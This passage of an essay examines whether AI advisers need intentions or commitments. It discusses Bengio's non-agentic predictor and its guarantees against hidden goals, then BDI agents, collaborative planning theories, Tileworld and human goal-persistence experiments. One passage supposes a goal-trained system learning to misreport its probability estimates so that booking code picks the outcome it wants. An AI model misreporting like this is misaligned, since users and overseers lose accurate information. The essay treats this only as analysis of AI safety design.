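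*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar point with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough, a player choosing 100 moves at random has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of playing a winning game. But trained Go programs win regularly, because their training searches for play that wins. So rarity alone offers little reassurance, and the argument depends on C, meaning that nothing in the Predictor's training searches for dangerous predictors, even by accident. Removing any reward for consequences is a good reason to expect this but doesn't prove it, and Bengio and colleagues accept that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Tests could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but they couldn't confirm it.

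The theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior's estimates, so it doesn't cover a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't show that the Predictor has no goals, because a predictor with a slight bias towards sending people by train could count as safe if the bias never led to the specified harm. The argument that the Predictor has no goals at all depends on how the training works.

### A predictor inside an agent

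As with the office program, a programmer could connect the finished Predictor to a payment system, and the combined system would buy tickets. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent this. The guarantees concern hidden goals that arise within the Predictor, not people who misuse an honest Predictor or the safety of agents that someone builds around it. A Scaffold may also use an untrusted agentic model to propose actions and the Predictor only to check them. The whole system can then be an agent even though the Predictor isn't.

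*AI Safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement. The Scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts their consequences. The goal and the plan still exist, but in code that people can inspect. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching such agents. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio believes the same Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, though critics doubt the approach would be that solid in practice.

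### Relabelling a chess classifier

Suppose someone trains a program to grade chess moves in any given position. The program seems to have no interest in winning. Then someone attaches a robot arm that plays whichever move gets the highest grade. The program now plays chess, and the only difference is that its output counts as a move instead of a classification.

This is a problem for how Fornasiere and colleagues separate goal-directed systems from predictors. They count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In their view, a classifier that has learned only to give high probability to the labels in its data is not goal-directed unless its designers distort it, for example by giving one label double weight. If the engine and the classifier can be the same program, we learn very little about a program by calling it a predictor.

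LawZero's researchers can accept much of this. They already say that agency may belong to the Scaffold, so they can treat the classifier and the arm together as an agent with a non-agentic part. Fornasiere and colleagues also allow that the way people deploy a language model can make it goal-directed. But if the classifier still has no goals when it plays chess, it must differ in some other way from a chess engine.

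Defenders of the distinction say that agents and predictors differ in what determines their outputs. A predictor's outputs depend only on what is true, while an agent's depend on what other people or machines will do with them, because the agent needs outputs that lead to a certain result. Suppose a fault makes the booking code buy the ticket with the *lowest* probability of arriving on time. An honest predictor still gives 0.95 for the train and 0.85 for the flight, so the code buys the flight. A system trained to get the traveller to Lyon, with the fault present during training, would learn to swap the two figures so that the code buys the train ticket.

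This is a useful test, but it doesn't sort chess programs as expected. If someone rewires a finished engine so that the arm plays the move the engine rates worst, an ordinary engine will keep rating moves as before, and lose. It would adapt only if its training continued or if it had some representation of the wiring. So while it is playing, the engine behaves just like the classifier, and the difference between them is in their training. Two identical programs could therefore differ in goal-directedness because of their histories. This is a problem if having a goal is supposed to be a present state of the system, but less of one if the claim is about risk, since a system that was never rewarded for outcomes is probably less likely to pursue them in situations nobody tested.

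A general predictor also supports the defenders' view better than the chess classifier does, because the classifier's grades are already based on the assumption that winning is good. The Scientist AI could predict equally well which move is most likely to win and which is most likely to lose, and the arm would play to win or lose depending on which prediction it followed. The goal comes from whoever chooses the question and connects the arm. Likewise, the traveller's rival could ask which itinerary is most likely to make the traveller late.

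Imitation is harder to deal with. A program trained only to match records of a grandmaster's games, with no reward for winning, can learn to predict her moves, and playing the predicted moves will still tend to win. The Scientist AI's data would record that she *played* a move without treating it as the best one, but a user could still ask what she would play next. Someone could likewise ask what an experienced travel agent would do now to get this client to Lyon, do it, and ask again. Each answer could be an honest prediction that attributes the commitment to Lyon to the travel agent, yet following the answers would amount to pursuing the travel agent's goal.

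Fornasiere and colleagues suggest not letting the public ask about agents' behaviour, because they worry about misuse. They give the example of a user asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. The same rule would stop someone from consulting the imaginary travel agent. It would also rule out some questions an adviser needs to ask, such as whether the traveller will get up, which partly determines whether he reaches Lyon.

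## The view that a competent adviser needs some of these states

A predictor that remembers nothing between questions may be a safe adviser, but it would be tiring to use. The traveller would have to explain his meeting, his daughter and his berth every time he asked about a train. Bridewell blames some of people's frustration with assistants such as Siri and Alexa on software that doesn't understand that people have goals, beliefs about how to achieve them and intentions to act accordingly. If he is right, a competent adviser has to represent commitments, though these can be the user's rather than its own.

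Suppose the traveller asks the consultant to keep an eye on his journey until he leaves. She might then have any of four states:

- an *attributed commitment*: in her file, the traveller is set on being at the meeting by nine and on taking the night train;
- a *plan for his place*: if she were him, she would take the night train;
- a *conversational commitment*: she will answer his question about berths, and ring him if the railway changes anything;
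- a *commitment to the outcome*: she is set on his being in Lyon by nine, and will keep working at it until he is there or can't be.

The adviser can have all of these states except the commitment to the outcome. Suppose her brother is competing for the contract the traveller hopes to win in Lyon, so she would be pleased if the traveller missed the meeting. She is still honest and takes pride in her work. She keeps an accurate file, sincerely thinks she would take the night train in his place, and rings when she said she would. But if he falls asleep in his chair at nine, she has no commitment that gives her a reason to wake him.

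This shows that the states can occur separately, though in practice they may often occur together. An adviser who wants her client to arrive will probably prepare the file more carefully.

### Intending that someone else succeed

Grosz and Kraus built their SharedPlans theory of collaboration around a distinction between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be the case. In their main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate intends to make the appetizer, and she intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna.

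An agent can only intend to do its own actions. Intending to do something commits the agent to working out how and eventually doing it, and requires it to believe that it can succeed. Kate's intention that Dan be able to make the lasagna stops her from adopting plans that she knows would get in his way, but she doesn't have to work out how to make one. If they own only one lasagna pan, she can't intend to use it for spinach squares while he needs it, so she makes mushroom puffs. The consultant can't intend to do the traveller's boarding for him, as Cohen and Levesque's definition also implied, but she can still be committed to it by intending that he succeed.

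The theory also has rules for helping. If Kate intends that something be so, doesn't believe that it is, and believes that she could bring it about, she will consider doing so. For example, if Dan can't cook because he has to collect his child from child care, Kate considers collecting the child herself, or helping indirectly by phoning Jon, who would then collect the child. Under a further rule, for partners in a shared plan, she considers helping when her saving on the whole joint task is large enough compared with the cost of the help. In each case she forms only a *potential* intention, which she must check against her other intentions before adopting it.

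If Kate intended only that the two of them make dinner, she could take the pan and leave Dan to make spaghetti, since they would still have dinner. Grosz and Kraus therefore give her a separate intention that Dan succeed in making the lasagna. But they concede that her *belief* that Dan intends to make lasagna, together with her intention about the dinner, could also keep her from taking the pan. They avoid this option because it would require a more complicated way of reconciling intentions. So even in their theory, a record of someone else's intention could have some of the same effects as intending that he succeed, provided that the agent has a commitment of its own that the record helps it fulfill.

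The consultant's commitment could be quite small, because she is more like a contractor than a partner. If Kate and Dan are renovating their house and hire someone to redo the floors, they intend that he succeed with the floors, but he needn't intend that they succeed with the renovation. Likewise, the traveller and the consultant both intend that she find him a route, but the theory doesn't require her to intend that he get to his meeting.

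The adviser needs her file on the client, because without it she might send him to the ticket office at seven, when he is collecting his daughter. But a rule against proposing anything that conflicts with his recorded plans would lead her to the same itinerary as intending him to succeed, at least while everything goes well.

Suppose the railway cancels a client's train. A consultant who only keeps a file on his trip may simply correct the file. One who intends for him to arrive will consider ringing him, and one who promised to ring will too. They differ in what they do if he doesn't pick up. The one who promised can leave a message and go home, while the one who intends for him to arrive will consider trying his neighbour or holding a seat on a flight in his name. Many clients would be grateful for that, but others would think she had overstepped.

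An adviser therefore seems to need the record and some promises about what it will do. If it also intends that the client succeed, it takes initiative in situations that nobody thought to mention. A designer can cover some of these situations with further promises, such as a promise to try a second number, but probably not all.

Caring about Dan's success doesn't make up for gaps in what Kate knows. The theory doesn't require her to know his recipe, so she may use all the mushrooms for her puffs without realising that his lasagna calls for some. Grosz and Kraus accept this because if partners shared every detail of their plans, they would need an enormous amount of communication. They offer the theory as a specification for building collaborative agents and don't claim it fully describes how people collaborate, so it is better evidence that a designer can separate these attitudes than that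 people separate them.

### Planning for being in someone else's place

The philosopher Allan Gibbard gives the adviser something closer to an intention of her own. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he argues that to conclude that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it. He extends this to judgements about other people. On his account, someone who thinks Julius Caesar should not have crossed the Rubicon plans not to cross it if she is in Caesar's situation, with his information, character and history.

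So when the consultant tells the traveller that he should take the night train, she is both reporting an estimate and planning to take that train if she is ever him, due in Lyon at nine with a daughter to collect at seven. That allows her to recommend the train even if she can never sleep on one. She doesn't have to endorse all his habits, and her plan for being him may include leaving for the station earlier than he usually would.

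The theory's main attraction is that it explains disagreement. Two consultants might agree on every fact about the trains, the flights and the traveller, and still disagree about what he should do. If each were only describing what she would like for herself, they wouldn't be contradicting each other. According to Gibbard, they have conflicting plans for the traveller's situation. The theory also explains how advice can lead to action. If the traveller accepts that the night train is the thing to take, he has the same plan as the consultant who recommended it, but he is in the situation the plan is for.

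The main objection is that the consultant will never be the traveller, and she knows it. People plan for things that may not happen, such as a fire, but they normally think these *could* happen to them. Her plan for being the traveller has almost none of the effects that Bratman expects of plans. It doesn't lead her to look for a berth, it doesn't conflict with her own plan to be in bed by ten, and she will never go to the station to carry it out. A critic can reasonably say that Gibbard is calling an evaluation a plan.

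Gibbard answers that thinking through choices one will never face can be practice for real ones. That explains why people might do it, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, since people can also practise evaluating.

Ties are another difficulty. The train and the flight are both worth 65, so the consultant may conclude that either would be fine. She then has no plan to take the train if she were in his place, and no plan to take the flight. She would also have neither plan if she hadn't yet looked at the figures, but then she would be undecided rather than indifferent. Gibbard needs to distinguish these two states, and critics have questioned whether he can do so using plans alone.

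Even if Gibbard is right, an adviser can plan what to do in someone else's place without being committed to that person's success. A chess player works out her opponent's best move so that she can prevent it. On Gibbard's account, she plans to make that move if she is her opponent, but she still intends to prevent it.

### Commitments in the conversation

People discussing a plan have goals for the conversation as well as goals for the plan. When the consultant mentions the early flight, she is trying to get the traveller to consider it. *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving* (Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson, 2003) defines the intentions behind utterances in roughly this way, as attempts to modify the speakers' shared problem-solving state.

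In *A Collaborative Problem-Solving Model of Dialogue*, Blaylock and Allen (2005) work out what that shared state contains. Each decision the two parties face has a "slot", which lists the options they have identified, their evaluations of each option, any restrictions they have placed on the choice, and the option they have adopted, if any. Each evaluation applies to an option within a particular slot, because the same option can be good for one purpose and bad for another. For example, the night train might be an excellent way to reach Lyon but a poor way to get some sleep. The parties can also rate an option as the best in its slot without adopting it.

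The two parties change the shared state by performing certain acts:

| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Puts an option on the list | The consultant mentions the night train |
| Adopt | Commits the parties to an option on the list | They settle on the night train |
| Abandon | Removes the commitment | They give up on the night train |
| Select | Starts work on an adopted objective | The consultant begins looking for a berth |
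| Defer | Stops the work but keeps the commitment | The line is busy, so she leaves it until later |
| Release | Ends the commitment because the parties believe they have achieved the objective | She has found a berth |

Abandoning and releasing both end a commitment, but only releasing implies success. An adviser that confused the two might stop looking for a berth because the traveller said he was tired of the subject, then tell him that everything was in order.

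Blaylock and Allen allow two agents to plan together while only one of them carries out the plan, as with the consultant and the traveller. But in their model, adopting an objective commits both agents to it, so the consultant's commitment depends on which objective they adopt. If it is finding a route, she can drop it once she has found one, but if it is getting the traveller to Lyon, she is committed to that outcome.

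*Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving*, by Allen, Teng and Galescu, adds a rule that makes the choice matter more. Neither the user nor the system can change the status of a shared goal alone. The rule suits a joint task but makes no sense for the traveller's trip, which he can call off without the consultant's consent. Their framework can represent this difference because each party also manages its own problem-solving state, separate from the shared one. The trip belongs in the traveller's individual state and the search for a route in the shared one.

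The system they describe, a first prototype from around 2018 to 2020, helps analysts model problems such as food shortages. In the sample dialogue, the user asks about food insecurity in Sudan. The system suggests looking at child malnutrition, the user agrees, and the system estimates that about 39% of children are malnourished. The user then supposes that El Niño, a climate pattern that affects harvests, will occur that year. The system proposes a plan for estimating the effect, waits for approval, and reports a 5% increase.

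The user asks what "we" can do about the increase. The system displays a diagram of causes, and the user picks out the planting date. With the user's agreement, the system simulates planting dates a week apart, from a month before the usual date to a month after. It uses 30 years of past weather, giving more weight to years that were more like El Niño years. Planting a week early gives the best result.

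The system adopts and carries out several goals in this conversation, all of which concern the analysis. Neither party adopts the goal of planting earlier in Sudan, and the system has no means of planting anything. One dialogue chosen by the developers doesn't show how well the system works, but it does show that a program can have conversational commitments without being committed to the action under discussion.

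Most of this research aimed to build systems that do more than advise. In *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, Ferguson and Allen (2007) hold that true collaboration requires execution and learning as well as reasoning, communication and planning, and they base their assistant on a formal theory of joint activity. An adviser can use these systems' methods of tracking state without taking on a partner's share of the work.

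### Wishes, candidate goals and adopted goals

People often ask for things that don't fit together. The traveller might ask an assistant to get him to Lyon by nine and to arrange breakfast in Paris at half past eight. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) describes a model for assistants whose users may delegate inconsistent or impossible tasks. The model was developed for CALO, a project to build a learning assistant for office workers.

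The model separates candidate goals, which may conflict with one another or with what the assistant can do, from adopted goals, which must be consistent. A single mechanism both adopts new goals and revises old commitments, since accepting the breakfast might mean giving up Lyon. The user can also give the assistant guidance and preferences about which tasks to take on and how to do them. Myers and Yorke-Smith call this guidance "advice", so in their system the user is the adviser and the assistant is the executor.

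The adopted goals in such a system are its own, because it has to carry out the tasks, but they differ from the user's goals. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of Alice, who means to attend a conference later in the year and has a CALO agent to help her. The agent may regularly review its goals and plans, look for alternatives, reschedule some tasks and suspend others, but Alice is the one who will attend the conference.

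An assistant that only advises can draw the same distinction between its user's wishes and adopted goals. If a traveller says he has always wanted to see the Alps and must be in Lyon by nine, the adviser should record the first as a wish and the second as an adopted goal. If it treated both as adopted goals, it would search unnecessarily for a route through the Alps.

Some recent systems track users' plans more informally. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, drafts a list of steps for a web task, lets the user edit it, and waits for approval before carrying it out. The draft is a recipe, and the user's approval turns it into an adopted plan. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse, also from 2025, stays closer to advice. It looks through a user's earlier chats, and their calendar if connected, and offers unrequested suggestions each day, such as restaurants for a coming trip.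 A program can do that with a record of the trip and a standing instruction to make suggestions, without intending that the user take the trip.

### The railway cancels the night train

At 22:00 the traveller is on the platform when the railway cancels the night train. He has paid for his berth, promised the client he would bring the contracts in person, and told a colleague to meet him off the train. One program that might advise him stored the itinerary when he adopted it, while another makes a new plan whenever someone asks it a question.

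The program with the store can notice the problem by itself. Wickler, Potter and colleagues, in *Planning and Choosing*, describe one way for an agent to do this. Its current plan includes a list of unresolved issues, and it has rules for adding to the list. Each rule contains a new belief, a condition on the current plan, and the issue to add if the belief arrives while the condition holds. In this case:

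- the new belief is that the night train isn't running;
- the condition is that the plan includes taking it;
- the issue is how to be in Lyon by nine.

The planner then looks for changes to the plan that would fix the problem. The early flight is still worth 65, so it beats staying at home. A video call won't work, because the contracts have to be delivered in person. At a minute past ten, the program suggests the flight and reminds him to tell his colleague to go to the airport instead of the station.

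The program that plans afresh does nothing at 22:00. When the traveller asks it for the next train to Lyon, it may offer him a comfortable one that arrives at ten. If he mentions the meeting, it finds the flight, and if he also mentions the contracts and the colleague, it can give the same advice as the other program. An adviser can therefore give a good answer without storing this information, as long as it gets the information somehow. But here the traveller has to supply it himself, on a crowded platform at 22:00.

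A program could also work out his goal instead of storing it. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treat the user's goals as a hidden fact that the assistant estimates by watching what the user does. Suppose the program thinks it equally likely that the traveller is going to a meeting and that he is visiting his sister. He asks for something that arrives before nine. With invented figures, 90% of people with a meeting would ask for that, and 10% of people visiting a sister. The probability that he has a meeting is then

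```
(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9
```

The program can recommend the flight on that basis without recording that anything is settled.

But knowing his goal isn't always enough. Suppose the colleague had written to the program at eight o'clock, before the cancellation, to ask where she should meet him. He had chosen the train by tossing a coin, so a program that knew all his beliefs and preferences, but not the result of the toss, couldn't have told her whether to go to the station or the airport. It would have needed to know which journey he had committed to. It could have learned this from a stored itinerary, from the receipt for the berth or by asking him, but in each case it would have had to represent that commitment as well as his beliefs and preferences.

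The store contains the program's beliefs about the traveller's commitments. One test of this is what should happen to an entry when the traveller changes his mind. Suppose that at 21:50 he gives up on the meeting and goes to join his friends at dinner without telling the program, which sends him the flight at 22:01 anyway. Its entry, "set on being in Lyon by nine", is now false. When he writes back to say so, the program should correct the entry, as the detective should correct his record of the shopping. It has no reason to bring the traveller back into line with the entry.

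If the program adopted the goal of getting him to Lyon, his change of mind would be an obstacle. The program might remind him how much the contract was worth, or fail to mention that the client would accept a postponement. It could have a rule to drop its goal when he dropped his, but then it would have to keep track of what he was committed to, so it would need the attributed commitment as well as its own.

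The format in which an adviser stores a plan doesn't settle whether the adviser intends to carry it out. Wickler and colleagues count the activities in an agent's current plan as that agent's intentions, which suits an agent that carries out its own plans. But if a designer used the same data structure for a traveller's itinerary, the definition would imply that the advising program intended to board the train. Wickler and colleagues also describe a plan's activities as things for *some* agent to perform, so a designer who stores a client's plan has to record whose plan it is and who will take each step.

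The store may also contain commitments of the program's own, such as "tell him about any change to his train". If a fault stops the message from going out, the program's behaviour needs correcting, not the entry. These commitments can have the structure that Bratman describes, on a small scale. While the program looks for a replacement, it keeps the goal of reaching Lyon by nine fixed and puts off choosing a taxi until it knows which airport the flight leaves from. This partial plan is for producing an itinerary, so the program can drop it once it has sent him a flight and a taxi that fit together, whether or not he gets into the taxi.

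## Does commitment do work that evaluation cannot?

While it searched for a replacement train, the advising program kept "Lyon by nine" fixed and put off choosing a taxi. A fast enough program could instead have compared every possible evening from scratch, and would probably have found the same flight. Bratman thinks creatures like us need adopted goals and plans. A decision theorist can agree that they help a slow reasoner, but doubt that they would serve any purpose if reasoning took no time or effort.

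### The Tileworld

Martha Pollack helped design the 1988 architecture, which filters out options that conflict with the agent's plans. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) tests a version of it in a simulated grid containing obstacles, tiles and holes. An agent earns a hole's score by pushing in enough tiles to fill it. New holes appear while the agent is busy, so it has to decide whether to think about them or carry on. The experimenter can vary how quickly the world changes and how the agent decides what to think about.

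An agent heading for one hole ignores the others unless

```
score of new hole − score of current hole > v
```

where v is a number the experimenter chooses. If v is very low, the agent considers everything. One version of its deliberation then compares the holes' "likely values":

```
likely value = score / (distance to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to tiles)
```

Suppose v is 5 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 12. The hole is 4 steps away and needs two tiles, which lie 1 and 3 steps from it, so its likely value is 12 / (4 + 8) = 1. Then a hole worth 18 appears. It scores 6 more than the current hole, which exceeds v, so the agent considers it. But the new hole is 12 steps away and its two tiles are each 6 steps from it, so its likely value is 18 / (12 + 24) = 0.5, and considering it wasted time. Next, a hole worth 14 appears one step away, with the single tile it needs right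 beside it. Its likely value is 14 / (1 + 2), or about 4.7, but the agent doesn't consider it because it scores only 2 more than the current hole, which is less than v.

This calculation is so quick that the agent might as well do it for every hole. Pollack and Ringuette noted that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple, a remark Cariani quotes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*.

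David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler Tileworld in 1991 to study how often an agent should reconsider. They measured an agent's effectiveness as the points it scored divided by the points it could have scored. Their bold agent reconsidered only after finishing with its current hole, their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and a third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks.

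Cariani reports that the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reopening questions. When the world changed very fast, the cautious agent did best, because a bold agent can spend a long time walking towards a hole that has already closed, or miss a better one that has just opened.

A cautious agent spends more time planning, so faster planning ought to favour it. If planning took no time and estimates were accurate, caution would have no disadvantage.

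If its estimates were rough, the cautious agent might still walk back and forth between two holes without filling either, because it judged one slightly better at one tick and the other slightly better at the next. Sticking with its first choice would prevent this, even if thinking took no time. But better estimates would prevent it too, so commitment would still be making up for a weakness in the agent's evaluations.

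### When to reopen a plan

Most agents shouldn't be completely bold or completely cautious, so they need a rule for when to reconsider. The 1988 design did not specify one. Cariani's proposal, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, starts from the requirement that applying the rule must take much less effort than deliberating, so the rule will sometimes be wrong.

Cariani finds earlier rules too tied to one task, too crude or too demanding. Comparing the scores of holes works for an agent that wants as many points as possible. But suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as it can, has 97, and is crossing the grid to a hole worth 10 when a hole worth 3 opens beside the agent. Filling the nearer hole would finish the task, but an agent following the rule would ignore it because its score is lower.

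Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsider their plans at fixed intervals, which works for any task but ignores what has changed. A more sensitive rule would be to reconsider whenever an alternative was sufficiently more desirable overall. But deliberation consists mostly of working out how desirable the options are overall, so this rule would save very little deliberation.

Another approach treats reconsideration as reasoning about whether to reason. In a model by Schut and colleagues, the agent divides its average distance from places on the grid by its estimate of how many new holes have appeared. It carries on towards its current hole if the result is larger than its distance from that hole. For example, if its hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 12, it carries on after one new hole (12/1 = 12, which is more than 6) but reconsiders after three (12/3 = 4, which is less than 6).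 Cariani objects that this leaves out equally important factors, such as how many points the new holes are worth. The comparison is also so rough that calling it reasoning about whether to reason adds little.

Cariani suggests looking at the separate factors that make an option desirable, and only at those the agent already knows or can estimate almost for free. The agent should reopen its plan if, for at least one such factor i,

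```
dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ
```

Here dᵢ is how good an option is on factor i, and the threshold τᵢ is how big an improvement on that factor has to be to count. Each factor can have its own threshold.

Suppose the traveller has settled on the night train, which costs 30, and will reconsider only if he can save more than 15. The flight costs 20, so it doesn't meet that condition. If the airline cuts the fare to 5, he can save 25, so he recalculates the flight's expected value, which has risen from 65 to 80. The train is still worth 65. He didn't need to think about fog until the saving exceeded 15.

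This is a sensible rule, but it will raise false alarms. A free bus that arrives at noon would make the traveller reconsider, even though it is useless to him. The rule will also miss some good options. Another night train might be slightly cheaper, more comfortable and more punctual, and clearly better overall, without passing any single threshold. Cariani accepts that a rule that takes little effort to apply must be imperfect, and calls for simulations to compare it with the alternatives.

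Cariani thinks a designer needn't care much whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires, as long as they have a different role in the system. So a separate store of adopted plans could be good engineering even if intention isn't a basic kind of mental state.

### People who walk to the farther restaurant

The Tileworld tests what would be useful to an agent, but it can't show how people choose. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares people's moves in a simple computer game with those of a program that keeps maximising expected reward.

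Fifty students steered a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid with two equally distant restaurants. At each step, the character had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring square. The students were asked to reach either restaurant in as few steps as possible, with extra pay for efficiency. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment.

In the tenth and last round, the researchers arranged the drift themselves. As soon as a student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the game pushed the character one square the opposite way. The restaurant the student had been heading for was now two steps farther away than the other. None of the students reported noticing anything unusual.

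The comparison program used a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions over time. It calculated the long-run reward of each move from the current square and kept no record of where it had been going. The researchers added randomness to make its play imperfect, like a person's, but this didn't bias it towards either restaurant.

| Where the drift left the character | People who kept to the original restaurant | Program |
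|---|---|---|
| Farther from it, in the arranged round | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Equally far from both, by chance | 30 of 41 rounds | 26 of 52 rounds |
| Farther from it, by chance | 12 of 14 rounds | 0 of 10 rounds |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a distinct mental state beyond desire. The results are evidence against the idea that people choose afresh at every step by maximising reward. But two extra steps is a small loss, and looking at the map again takes effort. A reward-maximiser that subtracted this effort from its reward might also keep going. The program they tested had no penalty for thinking, so the experiment doesn't distinguish a basic state of commitment from a habit that saves thought.

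The results of their next experiments are harder to explain by people simply not bothering to look. Barriers on the grid created crossroads where one path led to only one restaurant and the other kept both within reach. The two paths were equally good, and the program was equally likely to take either. Twenty new participants increasingly favored the path to a single restaurant as the round went on, taking it an estimated 65% of the time when the crossroads came after two steps and 86% when it came after four.

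In a repeat with online participants, 64% took the path that ruled out one restaurant when the crossroads came after four steps. When it came right at the start, 34% did, so people tended to keep both restaurants available. Another group saw almost the same maps, with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths stayed open. They had no clear preference at either point, which suggests that the layout of the barriers didn't cause the difference.

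People kept their options open before they had settled on a restaurant and closed them off afterwards, which is roughly what Bratman would expect. But closing them off also removes a later decision, so the pattern also fits the view that commitment only saves effort.

People also over-persist in longer tasks. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (vmPFC is a region at the front of the brain), participants collected one kind of seafood over many rounds and received the reward only when the net was full. They stuck with their choice more than an optimal model did. *Building momentum* proposes that people project a goal's future value from its momentum. In simulations, this method performed nearly as well as an optimal strategy as long as the goal's prospects changed gradually. So people may hold on too long because they use a simple method that usually works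 well enough, much as boldness does in a slow Tileworld.

### Written plans in language-model agents

A designer can test the effect of a written plan on a language-model agent by adding or removing the plan. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan et al., 2025) does this with an agent that carries out tasks on websites. A planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, and an executor turns the steps into clicks and typing.

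On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, the trained executor succeeded about 37% of the time without a planner and about 44% of the time with a plan written at the start. When the planner rewrote the plan after every action, the success rate rose to about 54%, and to about 58% when the system also wrote out its reasoning.

Having a plan helped, but sticking to the original one didn't. The best version reconsidered its plan as often as Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent. But it always kept the user's goal, and rewriting a plan is different from forgetting it, since the new version can keep most of the old one. The planner was also an additional trained model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training and computation. A better test of commitment would use the same planner throughout, vary how long it had to wait before rewriting the plan, and account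 for the computation each rewrite used.

### If thinking were free

Roy's *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents* offers a way to picture commitment fading out. An agent that intends an outcome first removes every option whose probability of achieving that outcome is below some threshold p. It then chooses among the remaining options by its ordinary preferences.

If the traveller intends to reach the meeting and sets p at 0.9, he keeps the night train (0.95) on his list and removes the flight (0.85). He then has one less option to think about, but he will also ignore the flight when its fare drops to 5, even though it is then worth 15 more to him than the train. At p = 0 he removes nothing, and Roy points out that he is then an ordinary maximiser of expected value. An agent that could compare all its options instantly and accurately would have no reason to set p above 0, at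 least when acting alone.

Cariani doubts that deliberation will ever take little computation in general. A fast computer may be able to compare the options on a small grid, but there is no fixed list of options to compare when choosing what to talk about next or how to finish a half-written script. This is a good reason to expect commitments to remain useful in practice, but it doesn't show that they do more than help a limited reasoner.

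Other people may provide a better reason to commit. Bratman also values plans because they make an agent predictable. *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the restaurant game in four settings, with 50 new participants in each.

| Setting | Participants who kept to the original restaurant after the arranged drift |
|---|---|
| Alone in a room | 56% |
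| Alongside a program they took for another player | 88% |
| Alongside another person | 92% |
| With someone reading a book behind them | 86% |

The players shared a map, but the instructions in the second setting made clear that they could go to the same restaurant without affecting each other's rewards. They still went to a different restaurant from the program in 70% of rounds. They seemed to be respecting the program's claim to a restaurant, because they did this 71% of the time when the program revealed its destination first, but only 55% of the time when the players revealed theirs first. The 55% figure comes from 29 rounds and could easily be chance.

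Company makes people stick to their choices, but this isn't quite evidence that coordination requires them to, because the person with the book had no stake in which restaurant anyone chose. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people see perseverance as a virtue and feel they have to live up to it in public. Persevering didn't benefit anyone here, and after the arranged drift, participants wasted an average of 1.24 steps when alone and 2.48 alongside another person.

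A Tileworld with two agents would be a fairer test. Each agent would score more if it avoided the hole the other was heading for, and the experimenter could gradually reduce planning time to zero. At zero, boldness should no longer give a single agent an advantage. If committed pairs still scored more than pairs that re-evaluated everything at each step, including each other's likely moves, commitment would be doing something that evaluation couldn't. If the re-evaluating pairs caught up, evaluation could handle other agents the way it handles the rest of the environment.

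In a simple grid, agents that only evaluate their options might well catch up with agents that commit. Two agents facing two equally good holes could start towards the same one, but once one of them is a step closer to it, both can work out who should go where. The closer agent's position then serves the same purpose as a commitment, because its first step has made that hole the better one for it.

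The traveller's coin toss is different because it changed nothing outside his head. The traveller has to remember the result and keep acting on it for his colleague to know where to meet him, and this would be true even if thinking took him no time or effort.

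## Does the difference lie inside the system or in its connections?

The office program could toss a coin and remember the result too. If Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in whether they display such a result or act on it, changing one line of code should turn one into the other. We could test this by removing the step that acts from an agent program and seeing which of the remaining parts still have a use.

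### An agent loop, line by line

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give the main loop of a program with beliefs, desires and intentions. In slightly plainer words, it runs like this:

```
set up beliefs, desires and intentions
repeat
    options  := generate options from the event queue
    selected := deliberate over options
    add selected to the intentions
    execute an action, if an intention calls for one now
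    collect new external events
    drop desires and intentions that have succeeded
    drop desires and intentions that are now impossible
```

They start from what an air-traffic system needs. It can sense only part of the world at a time, such as the wind where one aircraft is flying, so it has to store beliefs. It also needs objectives, or desires, but it could work these out afresh each time, so it doesn't strictly have to store them. It does have to store intentions, because it can reconsider its choice only occasionally and must keep track of it in between.

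Intentions here are just the output of the most recent selection, so the consultant's itinerary would also count as one. But later steps of the loop keep using the stored intentions, while the consultant can forget her itinerary once she has printed it.

Suppose a program like this is managing the traveller's journey when the railway cancels the night train at 22:00. The cancellation enters the event queue. The option generator searches a library of plans, each with an *invocation condition* (the event that makes it relevant) and a *precondition* (what must hold for it to work). A video call is relevant but fails its precondition, because the traveller has to deliver the contracts in person. The early flight meets both conditions, and deliberation selects it.

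The program adds the flight to its intentions as a stack of plans, with "be in Lyon by nine" at the bottom, "take the early flight" above it, and "buy a ticket" on top. It can buy a ticket now, so the execute step submits the payment. The confirmation arrives as a new event. The program then drops the intention to buy a ticket, which has succeeded, and the intention to take the night train, which has become impossible.

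### Deleting the execute step

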